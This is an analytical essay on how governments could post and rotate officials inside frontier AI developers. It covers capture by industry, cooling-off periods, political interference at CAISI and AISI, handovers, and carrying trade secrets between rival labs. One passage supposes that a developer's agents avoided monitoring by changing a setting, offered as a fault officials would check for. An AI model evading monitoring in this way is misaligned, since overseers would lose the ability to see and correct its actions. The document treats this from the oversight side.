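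Time in government seems to reduce the bias that officials bring from industry. Texas McCombs' *When Regulators Hire Industry Experts, Does That Sharpen Oversight — or Soften It?* describes research on SEC accountants who had worked for large audit firms. They were less likely to detect an error in a company's accounts when their old firm had audited the company, even though they had nothing to gain from missing it. This bias faded over several years.

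deHaan and colleagues, by contrast, found no systematic difference between SEC trial lawyers who had come from private firms and the rest, though with a smaller sample. An accountant scanning for errors may rely more on old habits than a lawyer pursuing a case that colleagues have already chosen.

The risk of cultural capture grows the longer an official stays at a developer, but loyalty to a former employer weakens with time in government. An engineer whom AISI recruited from OpenAI might therefore judge OpenAI better after a few years away, so it would be sensible to send the engineer to a different developer first.

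Shares can create a larger conflict of interest than a possible future job. Someone who kept $1 million of a developer's shares would lose $50,000, about a quarter of AISI's top ordinary salary, if a bad report cut the price by 5 percent. Ian Hogarth, who co-founded AISI and now chairs it, sold his stake in Anthropic after joining, a decision he called "expensive". Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the beginning of 2023 and could soon be worth $900 billion, according to The New York Times. A government has to require anyone posted inside a developer to sell such shares, but each rise in a developer's value makes it harder to hire the people who built its models.

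### The last months of a tour

Officials with a fixed end date know when to start looking for another job, and the shorter the tour, the larger the share of it they spend looking. A six-month search, for example, would fill half of a one-year tour but only a sixth of a three-year tour.

Some evidence suggests that officials behave differently shortly before they leave. In the SEC study, lawyers about to leave for private firms charged fewer chief executives in their last year, though they did not collect significantly lower damages. deHaan and colleagues regard such charges as aggressive partly because they antagonise influential people, so one would expect a lawyer looking for a job to avoid them. But a comparison of each lawyer's last year with their earlier years found no difference. Only 15 lawyers had suitable cases for that comparison, too few to settle the question.

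Lucca and colleagues also cite a 1986 study of the Federal Communications Commission, the American broadcasting and telecoms regulator. It found that commissioners who later worked in the industry voted more in its favour during their final year in office. *Closing the Revolving Door* (Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, 2023) cites the same study as evidence against a general bias towards industry. Both readings can be right if the commissioners were even-handed until they began to think about leaving.

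The Chinese audit partners who demanded more corrections in their last year with a client seem to contradict this, but most presumably still had a job at their audit firm. A posted official with a permanent government job would have similar security, while one on a 24-month contract that ends with the posting would not. The government could therefore remove much of the problem by guaranteeing a job at headquarters after the tour, especially if the official had to accept or refuse it before the final months.

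American ethics law requires officials to step aside from matters involving a company while they negotiate a job with it, according to Open Casebook's *Revolving Doors*. An examiner who oversees six banks can hand one of them to a colleague, but an official posted at a single developer would have no work left there and would have to leave the site the day talks began. Leaving is the right result, but it gives the official a reason to delay formal talks and stay friendly with the developer in the meantime. It would help if headquarters had a replacement ready and did not treat officials as disloyal for declaring early that they were interested in a job there.

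### Cooling-off periods

Cooling-off rules differ mainly in whether they forbid the new job or only some of the work.

| Officials | What the rule restricts | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Senior American bank examiners | Paid work for a bank where they were a senior examiner for at least two months of their last year | One year |
| American aviation inspectors and their supervisors | Representing an airline they oversaw in its dealings with the FAA | Two years |
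| Higher-paid American federal staff | Contacting their old agency on someone else's behalf to influence it | One year |
| British civil servants | Decided case by case; the government can require a wait or forbid lobbying | Usually up to two years |

Only the bank rule would clearly stop an official from going straight to work for the developer they had just overseen. Under the aviation rule, which Congress passed after the Southwest Airlines case, an inspector can join the airline at once as long as someone else deals with the FAA. The general federal rule is similar. Kalmenovitz and colleagues explain that a former official may still advise a new employer behind the scenes. That advice could be valuable to an AI developer, since it might include which questions officials always ask and which logs they never open.

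The general rule also applies only above a certain salary, which in 2021 was $172,400 in basic pay, not counting bonuses or supplements for expensive cities. Kalmenovitz and colleagues examined the records of 22 million federal employees and found suspiciously many paid just below the threshold in 33 agencies. They estimate that 49 percent of staff in those agencies held down their own pay, by an average of $6,400, to avoid the restriction. In *Sorting for K Street*, Wirsching found the same behaviour among congressional staff, who face a one-year lobbying ban above a certain salary. CAISSI's advertised maximum of $195,200 may include a city supplement, so many of its researchers could fall below the threshold without holding down their pay. A rule for posted officials should depend on the job they did, not on their salary.

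Decent evidence suggests that such restrictions make officials stricter. SEC staff were exempt from the general rule until 2013. Once it applied, attorneys above the salary threshold began to bring more enforcement actions. deHaan and colleagues found that lawyers bound for specialist firms were tougher, which seems to contradict this. But they compared people who chose different careers, and talented lawyers may both win bigger cases and get better offers. The rule change affected people who had not chosen it, so it is better evidence that outside jobs cause some leniency.

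The ban also deters some people from applying. In the model that Kalmenovitz and colleagues built from these results, extending the ban to two years would reduce leniency by 0.5 percent and the supply of staff by 0.13 percent. Abolishing it would increase leniency by 1.7 percent and recruitment by 0.2 percent. These effects are small, but they are averages across the whole federal government. A ban would probably deter more people in AI, where skills are rare and outside pay is so much higher. NIST already hires for CAISI under special rules for occupations with a "severe shortage of candidates". Tabakovic and Wollmann, who have the strongest evidence of leniency, also warn against concluding that cooling-off periods are the answer, because such periods could deter talented people and remove a reason to work hard.

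Sheila Bair, a former head of the FDIC, has called for a lifetime ban on regulators working for financial institutions they have regulated, PBS reported. Under a similar ban for AI, an official who had rotated through all five frontier developers could never work for any of them. Even a two-year ban could shut officials out of most of the industry if it covered every developer they had ever overseen. The bank examiners' rule avoids this by counting only the institutions overseen in the last year. Under a similar rule, an official who had spent that year at Anthropic would have to wait before joining Anthropic, but could go straight to Google DeepMind.

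A government could also pay former officials during the waiting period. If ten officials served two-year tours, about five would leave each year. Paying each of them for a year at CAISSI's top rate would cost just under $1 million, or a tenth of the centre's budget. That is a large expense for CAISSI, but it is very small compared with the harm from a missed warning. The payments would let the government impose a real ban without asking people to live on their savings.

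### Pressure from the government

The government also has its own interests. It may want good news about a company it has praised, bad news about one it is fighting, or no news before an election.

CAISI had three heads within a year. In April 2026 it appointed Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic and OpenAI. He had moved across the country and given up Anthropic equity to take the job, according to Tom's Hardware. The government pushed him out after four days. The Washington Post reported that White House officials were concerned about his ties to Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. Chris Fall replaced him and resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has since also been acting director.

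Past work for a developer is a legitimate concern. But Burns had already given up his equity, as conflict-of-interest rules usually require, and the quarrel between the White House and his former employer makes it hard to tell whether the objection to him was about a conflict of interest or politics. The next engineer who gets such an offer will know that someone can give up a fortune, move house and be out of work within a week.

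In March the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk because the company refused to lower its guardrails on autonomous weapons, and by May two lawsuits were under way. A federal official posted at Anthropic that spring would have been working inside a company that was in a legal fight with the official's own employer. Even if the official had been perfectly fair, staff would have had good reason to wonder who was reading the official's notes.

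In November 2026 the Associated Press, citing two former officials who did not want to be named, reported that CAISSI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings to please the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

Both effects are possible. AISI's *Misuse Red Team*, a job advertisement from September 2026, promises "direct lines to No. 10", and a finding about a dangerous model is more likely to lead to action if the prime minister hears of it quickly. The American arrangement is more worrying because it is informal, so there may be no record of what the White House asked for or what staff left out. Since CAISSI no longer publishes its research, outsiders have no finished report to compare with what officials say in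 private. AISI isn't fully open either. Its staff sign strict non-disclosure agreements, according to Mint, so an official whose minister suppressed a finding could not easily tell the public.

### Officials inside private firms

Leicht argues that permanent oversight from inside a developer is necessary but too intrusive for the government to do directly. He writes that the Chinese Communist Party does this across most of Chinese industry, and that Americans have been right to see a problem with involving political officials in companies' daily business. He wants private evaluators to stand between the government's chain of command and the people with deep access to some of the world's most important companies.

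In September 2019, the Chinese city of Hangzhou announced that it would assign 100 officials to 100 private companies, including the internet company Alibaba and the carmaker Geely. The city said the officials would improve communication and help projects along, and Alibaba said its official would not interfere in its operations. Many observers, however, saw the plan as a way for the state to watch and influence private firms.

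A nuclear inspector at an American power plant also works for a government inside somebody else's business, but doesn't attract the same suspicion as the Hangzhou officials. The inspector has a published manual, a limited subject and a formal process for disputing findings, while the Hangzhou officials had a vague job that combined helping companies with representing the state. A posted official at an AI developer could end up closer to either, depending on what the law said the official was there to find out. If the instruction is to examine the controls on dangerous models, the company can object when the official starts asking about political donations, but an instruction to "liaise" is too broad to support that objection.

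Leicht's alternative doesn't keep politics out either. He expects that, without a new law, the White House would start an investigation by phoning a developer's chief executive to ask that the evaluators be let in. The evaluators would have a government contact to call if they saw something alarming. Leicht acknowledges that this dependence on executive pressure is objectionable. His private layer has a real advantage, because a president couldn't read a private evaluator's notes as easily as an official's. But the president could still decide which developers to investigate and which findings to ignore.

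Private evaluators have an advantage over posted officials when departments compete for control. Several parts of the American government want to run AI policy, and Leicht points out that expertise built up in one department may be wasted if another wins. The losing department might recall its official halfway through a tour, whereas an evaluator could continue working for a new client.

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, would move even more of the work out of government. Private bodies, authorised and overseen by the state, would certify developers that chose to join, and those developers would get protection from some lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. The bodies would compete with one another, including on cost, and Ball includes safeguards against a race to the bottom. This would reduce the danger of political control,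 but it would replace an official who hopes for a job in two years' time with a certifier that needs the developer's business now. That may be worse, since factory auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier or its agent paid for the audit.

### Would longer tours keep politics out?

Longer tours give politicians fewer chances to choose the official. During a four-year presidency, one-year tours would let the administration fill each post four times. Three-year tours would let it do so once or twice, and an official appointed late in one presidency would still hold the post well into the next. A developer might also find it easier to trust someone the previous government chose.

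This protection doesn't work if the government can recall the official whenever it likes. Burns's four days show that an appointment's stated length is a poor guide to how long it will last. A guaranteed term protects an official if removal is allowed only for stated reasons, such as misconduct or a conflict of interest. A tour limit doesn't provide that guarantee. The NRC's four-year minimum for relocated resident inspectors comes closer, though it allows exceptions.

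A guaranteed term also protects officials who should be removed. If an administration posted a loyal supporter to a developer it disliked, a secure five-year term would let that person keep harassing the company after the administration lost an election. It would equally protect an official who had grown too fond of the developer. The longer the guaranteed term, therefore, the more the selection method matters. Open competition among technical candidates would make a loyalist harder to appoint, and a term of two or three years would limit the damage from a bad choice.

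Keeping politicians at a distance has another drawback. Kalmenovitz and colleagues found that staff were most likely to protect their private-sector prospects in agencies with broad powers, little supervision by elected officials, and frequent contact with high-paying industries. A team inside a frontier developer that was well protected from political interference would fit that description almost exactly. The pattern doesn't prove that independence causes the behaviour, since powerful agencies may attract ambitious people anyway. But a government that made it harder for ministers to remove posted officials would have more reason to restrict which jobs those officials could take afterwards.

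## How can officials be rotated without losing knowledge or leaking secrets?

A government can keep most of what its officials know about a developer if it never replaces the whole team at once and keeps records that successors can use. Protecting the developer's secrets is harder. Because there are few frontier developers, an official who leaves one will often go next to a direct competitor, where the official's most useful knowledge may be information the first company wants to hide.

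### Staggered tours

Suppose a government has four posts at one developer and each tour lasts 30 months, which is about the best length in the simple model of learning and independence. If all four officials start together, they also leave together, and nobody on the new team remembers what the developer promised last year.

If arrivals are evenly spaced, a new official takes over a post every 7.5 months, when the other three have served 7.5, 15 and 22.5 months. The longest-serving official therefore always has at least 22.5 months' experience, and the newest never has more than 7.5.

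The government could start such a system by filling the posts one at a time, which would take 22.5 months. Or it could send all four officials at once and cut three of their tours short, but then one official would leave after 7.5 months, having only just learned the job. Filling the posts gradually seems better for an institute that is already short of staff.

Staggering rotations works less well if officials resign early or if each knows only one subject. A veteran who understands the monitoring software may never have attended a release meeting, so each official should learn a colleague's subject too.

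Staggered rotation can also preserve bad habits. A newcomer who joins three colleagues may pick up their habit of not recording failed first runs. To guard against this, newcomers could spend their first two weeks writing down whatever seems odd, before anyone explains it. Headquarters could reread the list a year later and ask what was done about each item.

### Time with the predecessor

The NRC's *Fuel Cycle Resident Inspection Program* (2026), which covers inspectors at nuclear fuel plants, aims for the old and new inspectors to overlap for about three months, but notes that this is often unrealistic because people resign or transfer at short notice. The agency may then send other qualified inspectors, or managers may decide that the inspector in the post has enough experience to work alone.

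The NRC's *Senior Resident and Resident Inspector Site Turnover* (2018) calls for the departing and new inspectors to spend at least one week together on site. The new inspector also completes a checklist, if possible within 60 days of arriving, that includes reading two years of inspection reports, going over two years of allegations, and meeting the manager who handles employees' concerns. The two inspectors also discuss which parts of the plant are normally closed and when they will next be accessible. The equivalent at an AI developer might be a large training run that happens twice a year.

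An outgoing official can introduce a successor to contacts, but those contacts won't necessarily trust the successor. An engineer who privately told one official about a skipped test may not want the next official to know who reported it. The outgoing official should ask the engineer before passing on the name, even if the successor loses a useful contact as a result.

A handover can also come at a bad time, as it did at Silicon Valley Bank. That is another reason to allow a short extension when a major release is close.

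### Records a successor will read

A successor also needs to know about disagreements that never became formal findings. When GAO asked the OCC to record more of its examiners' deliberations, the OCC objected that early drafts serve little purpose and that extra material makes important information harder to find, according to American Banker's *OCC needs better processes for avoiding regulatory capture*. This is a fair objection to keeping every draft, because a new official who inherited thousands would probably read very few.

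A one-page summary of each concern would be more useful, and would preserve the argument without the drafts. It could record what the official saw, how the developer replied, who in government disagreed, and when someone should check again.

The pages should have the same format for every developer. GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024) found that the FDIC had no central system for tracking what its examiners had asked banks to fix, which limited its ability to notice a risk emerging at several banks.

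But a central file on the weaknesses of every frontier developer would be an attractive target for hackers. Officials could reduce the damage from a theft by leaving the evidence at the developer and recording only what is needed to find it, such as the date and number of an alert. This works only if the developer has to keep the evidence.

Officials may also write less frankly if they expect outsiders to read their notes. Charnock and colleagues cite Capital One, an American bank that a federal court ordered to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. A law on postings would need to specify who can obtain officials' notes and when.

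### Comparisons and second readers

Horizontal reviews, in which several developers answer the same questions, let officials compare developers without moving between them. METR sent Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI a detailed questionnaire about their models' capabilities, internal AI use and monitoring. The answers included information the companies had not published, and METR noted that the companies varied in how thoroughly they tracked their internal use of computing power. An official who had worked only at the least thorough of the four might have thought its tracking was normal.

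These reviews are less likely to find problems that nobody thought to ask about. They can also make a shared fault look acceptable. If all five developers take two days to read weekend alerts, each will look average.

A second reader is an official who never works at the developer but reviews what the posted officials write. This reader has no friends at the company and hasn't learned to ignore its peculiarities, but would need to see some of the raw evidence to catch what the posted officials leave out. The OCC has a similar check, in which different staff review findings before the agency gives its final conclusions to a bank, according to GAO's *Big Bank Regulators at Risk of Influence* (2019).

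A second reader with too much power could make things worse. After FDIC examiners complained of being overruled, GAO recommended a process that would make managers consult the examination team before overruling it. The second reader should be able to question or add to a posted official's findings, but the file should keep the official's original version.

A government can also check an official's work after they leave. FDIC policy calls for a review of the working papers of any examiner-in-charge who joins a bank they examined in the previous 18 months. But GAO found that the agency had no process for finding out where departing employees were going, so it could easily miss cases that needed a review. A government could avoid this by requiring former posted officials to report new jobs for a set period.

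### The gap before returning

The NRC normally doesn't send inspectors back to the same fuel plant, but its reactor inspectors may in principle return after four years. With 30-month tours, a four-year gap would require an official to serve two tours elsewhere before returning to the first developer.

Even a complete ban on returning would cause few problems in ordinary times. An official could still serve one tour at each of five developers, which would take 12.5 years, and few are likely to stay that long. The ban would matter more after a serious incident, when the person best able to explain the developer's old safeguards might have left the year before. A sensible exception would let former officials come back for a few days to advise the investigators, but not to make decisions.

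### What rotation would cost

With four posts at each of five developers, a government would need 20 officials on site. The table counts a tour from the day an official takes over a post, adds a three-month overlap before that, and assumes $300,000 a year per person for pay and overheads.

| Tour | New arrivals a year | Extra full-time staff for overlap | Officials in their first six months in charge of a post | Yearly cost |
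|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 20 | 5 | 10 | $7.5 million |
| 30 months | 8 | 2 | 4 | $6.6 million |
| 60 months | 4 | 1 | 2 | $6.3 million |

Having outgoing and incoming officials overlap is fairly cheap. Lengthening tours from 30 months to 60 would save only $300,000 a year, too little to justify a greater risk of capture. The main problem with one-year tours is inexperience. Half of the officials would be in their first six months, and every developer would always have a handover in progress.

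AISI has over 100 technical staff, so the 22 people needed for 30-month tours would be about a fifth of them. It could probably manage this, though it would have to test fewer models or hire more people. The same plan would use two-thirds of CAISI's $10 million budget. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* calls the centre tiny and reports departures, so CAISI would have trouble finding the people even if Congress provided the money.

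The government would need to hire about four people a year instead of eight if each official served two 30-month tours at different developers. This would work only if developers accepted officials who had just worked at a competitor.

### Carrying secrets between rivals

An official at an AI developer learns from documents, such as its research plans, and also learns things nobody has written down, such as how its engineers approach a security problem or improve an agent's performance. Officials can still remember what they learned after they leave, even if the government stops them from taking documents.

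Suppose an official knows that one developer spent six months on a training method that failed. The official then rotates to a second developer, where a team proposes the same method. The official has no safety reason to warn them, and even a raised eyebrow could save the second company a lot of money at the first one's expense.

Suppose the official's first developer found that its agents could avoid monitoring by changing a setting. The official should check for the same weakness at the next developer, but asking about it may reveal that a competitor had the problem, because the knowledge that makes the official useful is also the first company's secret. Headquarters could ask every developer at once so that none could be sure which company had prompted the question, but with only five developers, they might guess.

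The government therefore has to decide which knowledge officials may use elsewhere. A reasonable rule would let them use what they know about safety faults to ask questions, but bar them from describing another company's systems or discussing ways to make models more capable. Some knowledge would fall into both categories, since a better way to supervise agents may also make them more productive. Officials would need someone at headquarters to consult about these cases.

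Developers already face much of this risk from their own staff, because California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, generally doesn't enforce agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor. Charnock and colleagues argue that embedded evaluators under strong enough restrictions could in some respects pose less risk than employees, who may be free to go straight to a rival. Government testers also already handle competitors' confidential material. AISI received prototypes from OpenAI, and CyberScoop reports that Anthropic gave British and American researchers access to its system for detecting jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's restrictions. So rivals will trust the same government with some secrets, though safeguards are probably less valuable to a competitor than training methods.

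### How banks and nuclear inspectors handle secrets

Bank regulators rotate examiners between direct competitors as a matter of policy. When the OCC announced its rotation plan in 2014, its head, Thomas Curry, said that sharing knowledge among examiners at different institutions would give the agency "a fresh and broader perspective", according to FedFin's *OCC to Rotate On-Site Examiners at Biggest U.S. Banks*. But many of a bank's secrets, such as its trading positions, lose their value quickly, while an AI developer's training method might help a competitor for years.

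International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors, who check that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons, have more limited access. They go to agreed "strategic points" within declared facilities, and the state may send its own people with them. This works because the inspectors have a narrow question to answer. An official looking for unknown faults at an AI developer can't agree in advance on every place to look.

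The European Central Bank's on-site inspections are a closer model. The bank being inspected provides secured offices and workstations in a lockable room, and gives inspectors read-only access to the relevant systems. American patent lawyers follow even stricter rules when they examine an opponent's source code. They read it on the opponent's secured computers and can't take copies away, and every inspection is logged.

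### Remedies and their side effects

Company-managed laptops would stop most documents from leaving an AI developer, but they could let the company see what an official was investigating. If an official opened files about a skipped test, for example, the team responsible could prepare its explanation before being questioned. An independent custodian could hold the activity logs and release them only if someone suspected a leak. Officials should also write their assessments on government devices, while code and transcripts stay on company devices.

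Allowing review only on site protects the most sensitive material, such as training code, even better. But the second reader would then have to rely on the posted official's description. The reader could ask another posted official to review the same code separately, then compare the two accounts. This would reveal disagreements, though both officials might miss the same problems.

Information barriers are rules that stop people working on one company from sharing what they know with people working on another. They work well between separate teams but not for an official who moves from one team to the other. They also make it harder to compare companies. The foreign supervisors who reviewed the OCC in 2013 complained that examiners inside banks talked too little to colleagues elsewhere, and strict barriers would create the same problem. A better rule would restrict the sharing of technical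 details but let officials discuss types of fault.

Time at headquarters between postings would let an official's knowledge of a developer's secrets go out of date. At the rate assumed in the simple model, about 61 percent of that knowledge would still be current after six months and 37 percent after a year, so six months is too short to remove the risk to the first developer. Knowledge that a method had failed could stay useful for much longer.

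If officials spent six months at headquarters after every tour, an average of ten would be there at any time with 12-month tours, four with 30-month tours, and two with 60-month tours. The total yearly cost would be $10.5 million with 12-month tours, more than CAISSI's whole budget, and $7.8 million with 30-month tours. Officials could do useful work at headquarters, such as training recruits or writing questions for horizontal reviews, so the government wouldn't lose all the money it spent on their time there.

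Cooling-off rules for bank examiners cover jobs at the bank they oversaw, because lawmakers worried about favours. For trade secrets, the greater danger is that an official moves to a competitor, so Charnock and colleagues suggest that restrictions could cover jobs at competitors too. This could close most of the industry to former officials and discourage people from applying for the government role, as could a ban covering every developer an official had overseen.

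Criminal penalties would affect fewer honest officials' careers. The American Trade Secrets Act already makes it a crime, punishable by dismissal and up to a year in prison, for federal employees to disclose a company's trade secrets without legal authority. Such penalties would deter someone from selling a file, but prosecutors would struggle to prove that an official gave a useful hint in conversation. A vague offence could also make officials afraid to warn a second developer about a dangerous fault, so the law should explicitly permit warnings that headquarters has approved.

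### Inspectors from a rival country

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes a much harder arrangement, with American and Chinese inspectors working inside each other's AI companies. This Whole-Lab Inspection would verify compliance with an agreement to slow AI development, such as one limiting how far AI systems could do AI research on their own. Inspectors would have broad physical access and read-only access to company messages, work logs, code and records of computer use. They could also direct AI agents to search this material for violations.

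According to the proposal, inspectors would see trade secrets, but this would add little to the risk of leaks. Employees already move between companies and discuss breakthroughs on Slack, and a determined state could bribe staff or break into the company's systems.

This is a good argument against assuming the secrets are safe now, but it probably understates how much more inspectors could learn. A spy usually gets only some of the information and may not know which parts matter. An inspector could ask an engineer to explain the information, or have an AI agent list every training method that had failed. An agreement might make this knowledge less useful at first by restricting what either side could build, but the inspectors would still have it if the agreement collapsed.

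The proposal compares the scheme to the inspections in which Americans and Russians counted each other's nuclear warheads. An inspector can count warheads without learning how to make one, but may have to understand a good deal about how a training run works to tell whether it breaks a limit on AI research.

Rotation makes sense for domestic officials, who may become too friendly with the developer. But foreign inspectors are more likely to remain loyal to a rival government, and each rotation would send home another person who knew the developer's methods. If China had four inspectors at each of five American developers on 30-month tours, eight would go home every year. American courts could do little to punish them for what they said there, and China would have to enforce any cooling-off period.

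The host country would therefore want a few inspectors who stayed a long time, while a sending country interested in the technology would have a reason to replace them often. AI Frontiers doesn't propose a tour length, but an agreement would need to set one and limit the total number of people who could serve.

A narrower version might be easier to accept. Foreign inspectors could check how much computing power is in use and the broad purpose of the largest jobs, while the host's own officials examined the code. Either side could then ask for a joint inspection of a suspicious job in a secured room. This would expose fewer secrets but also catch fewer violations, since a company might hide forbidden research among many small jobs.
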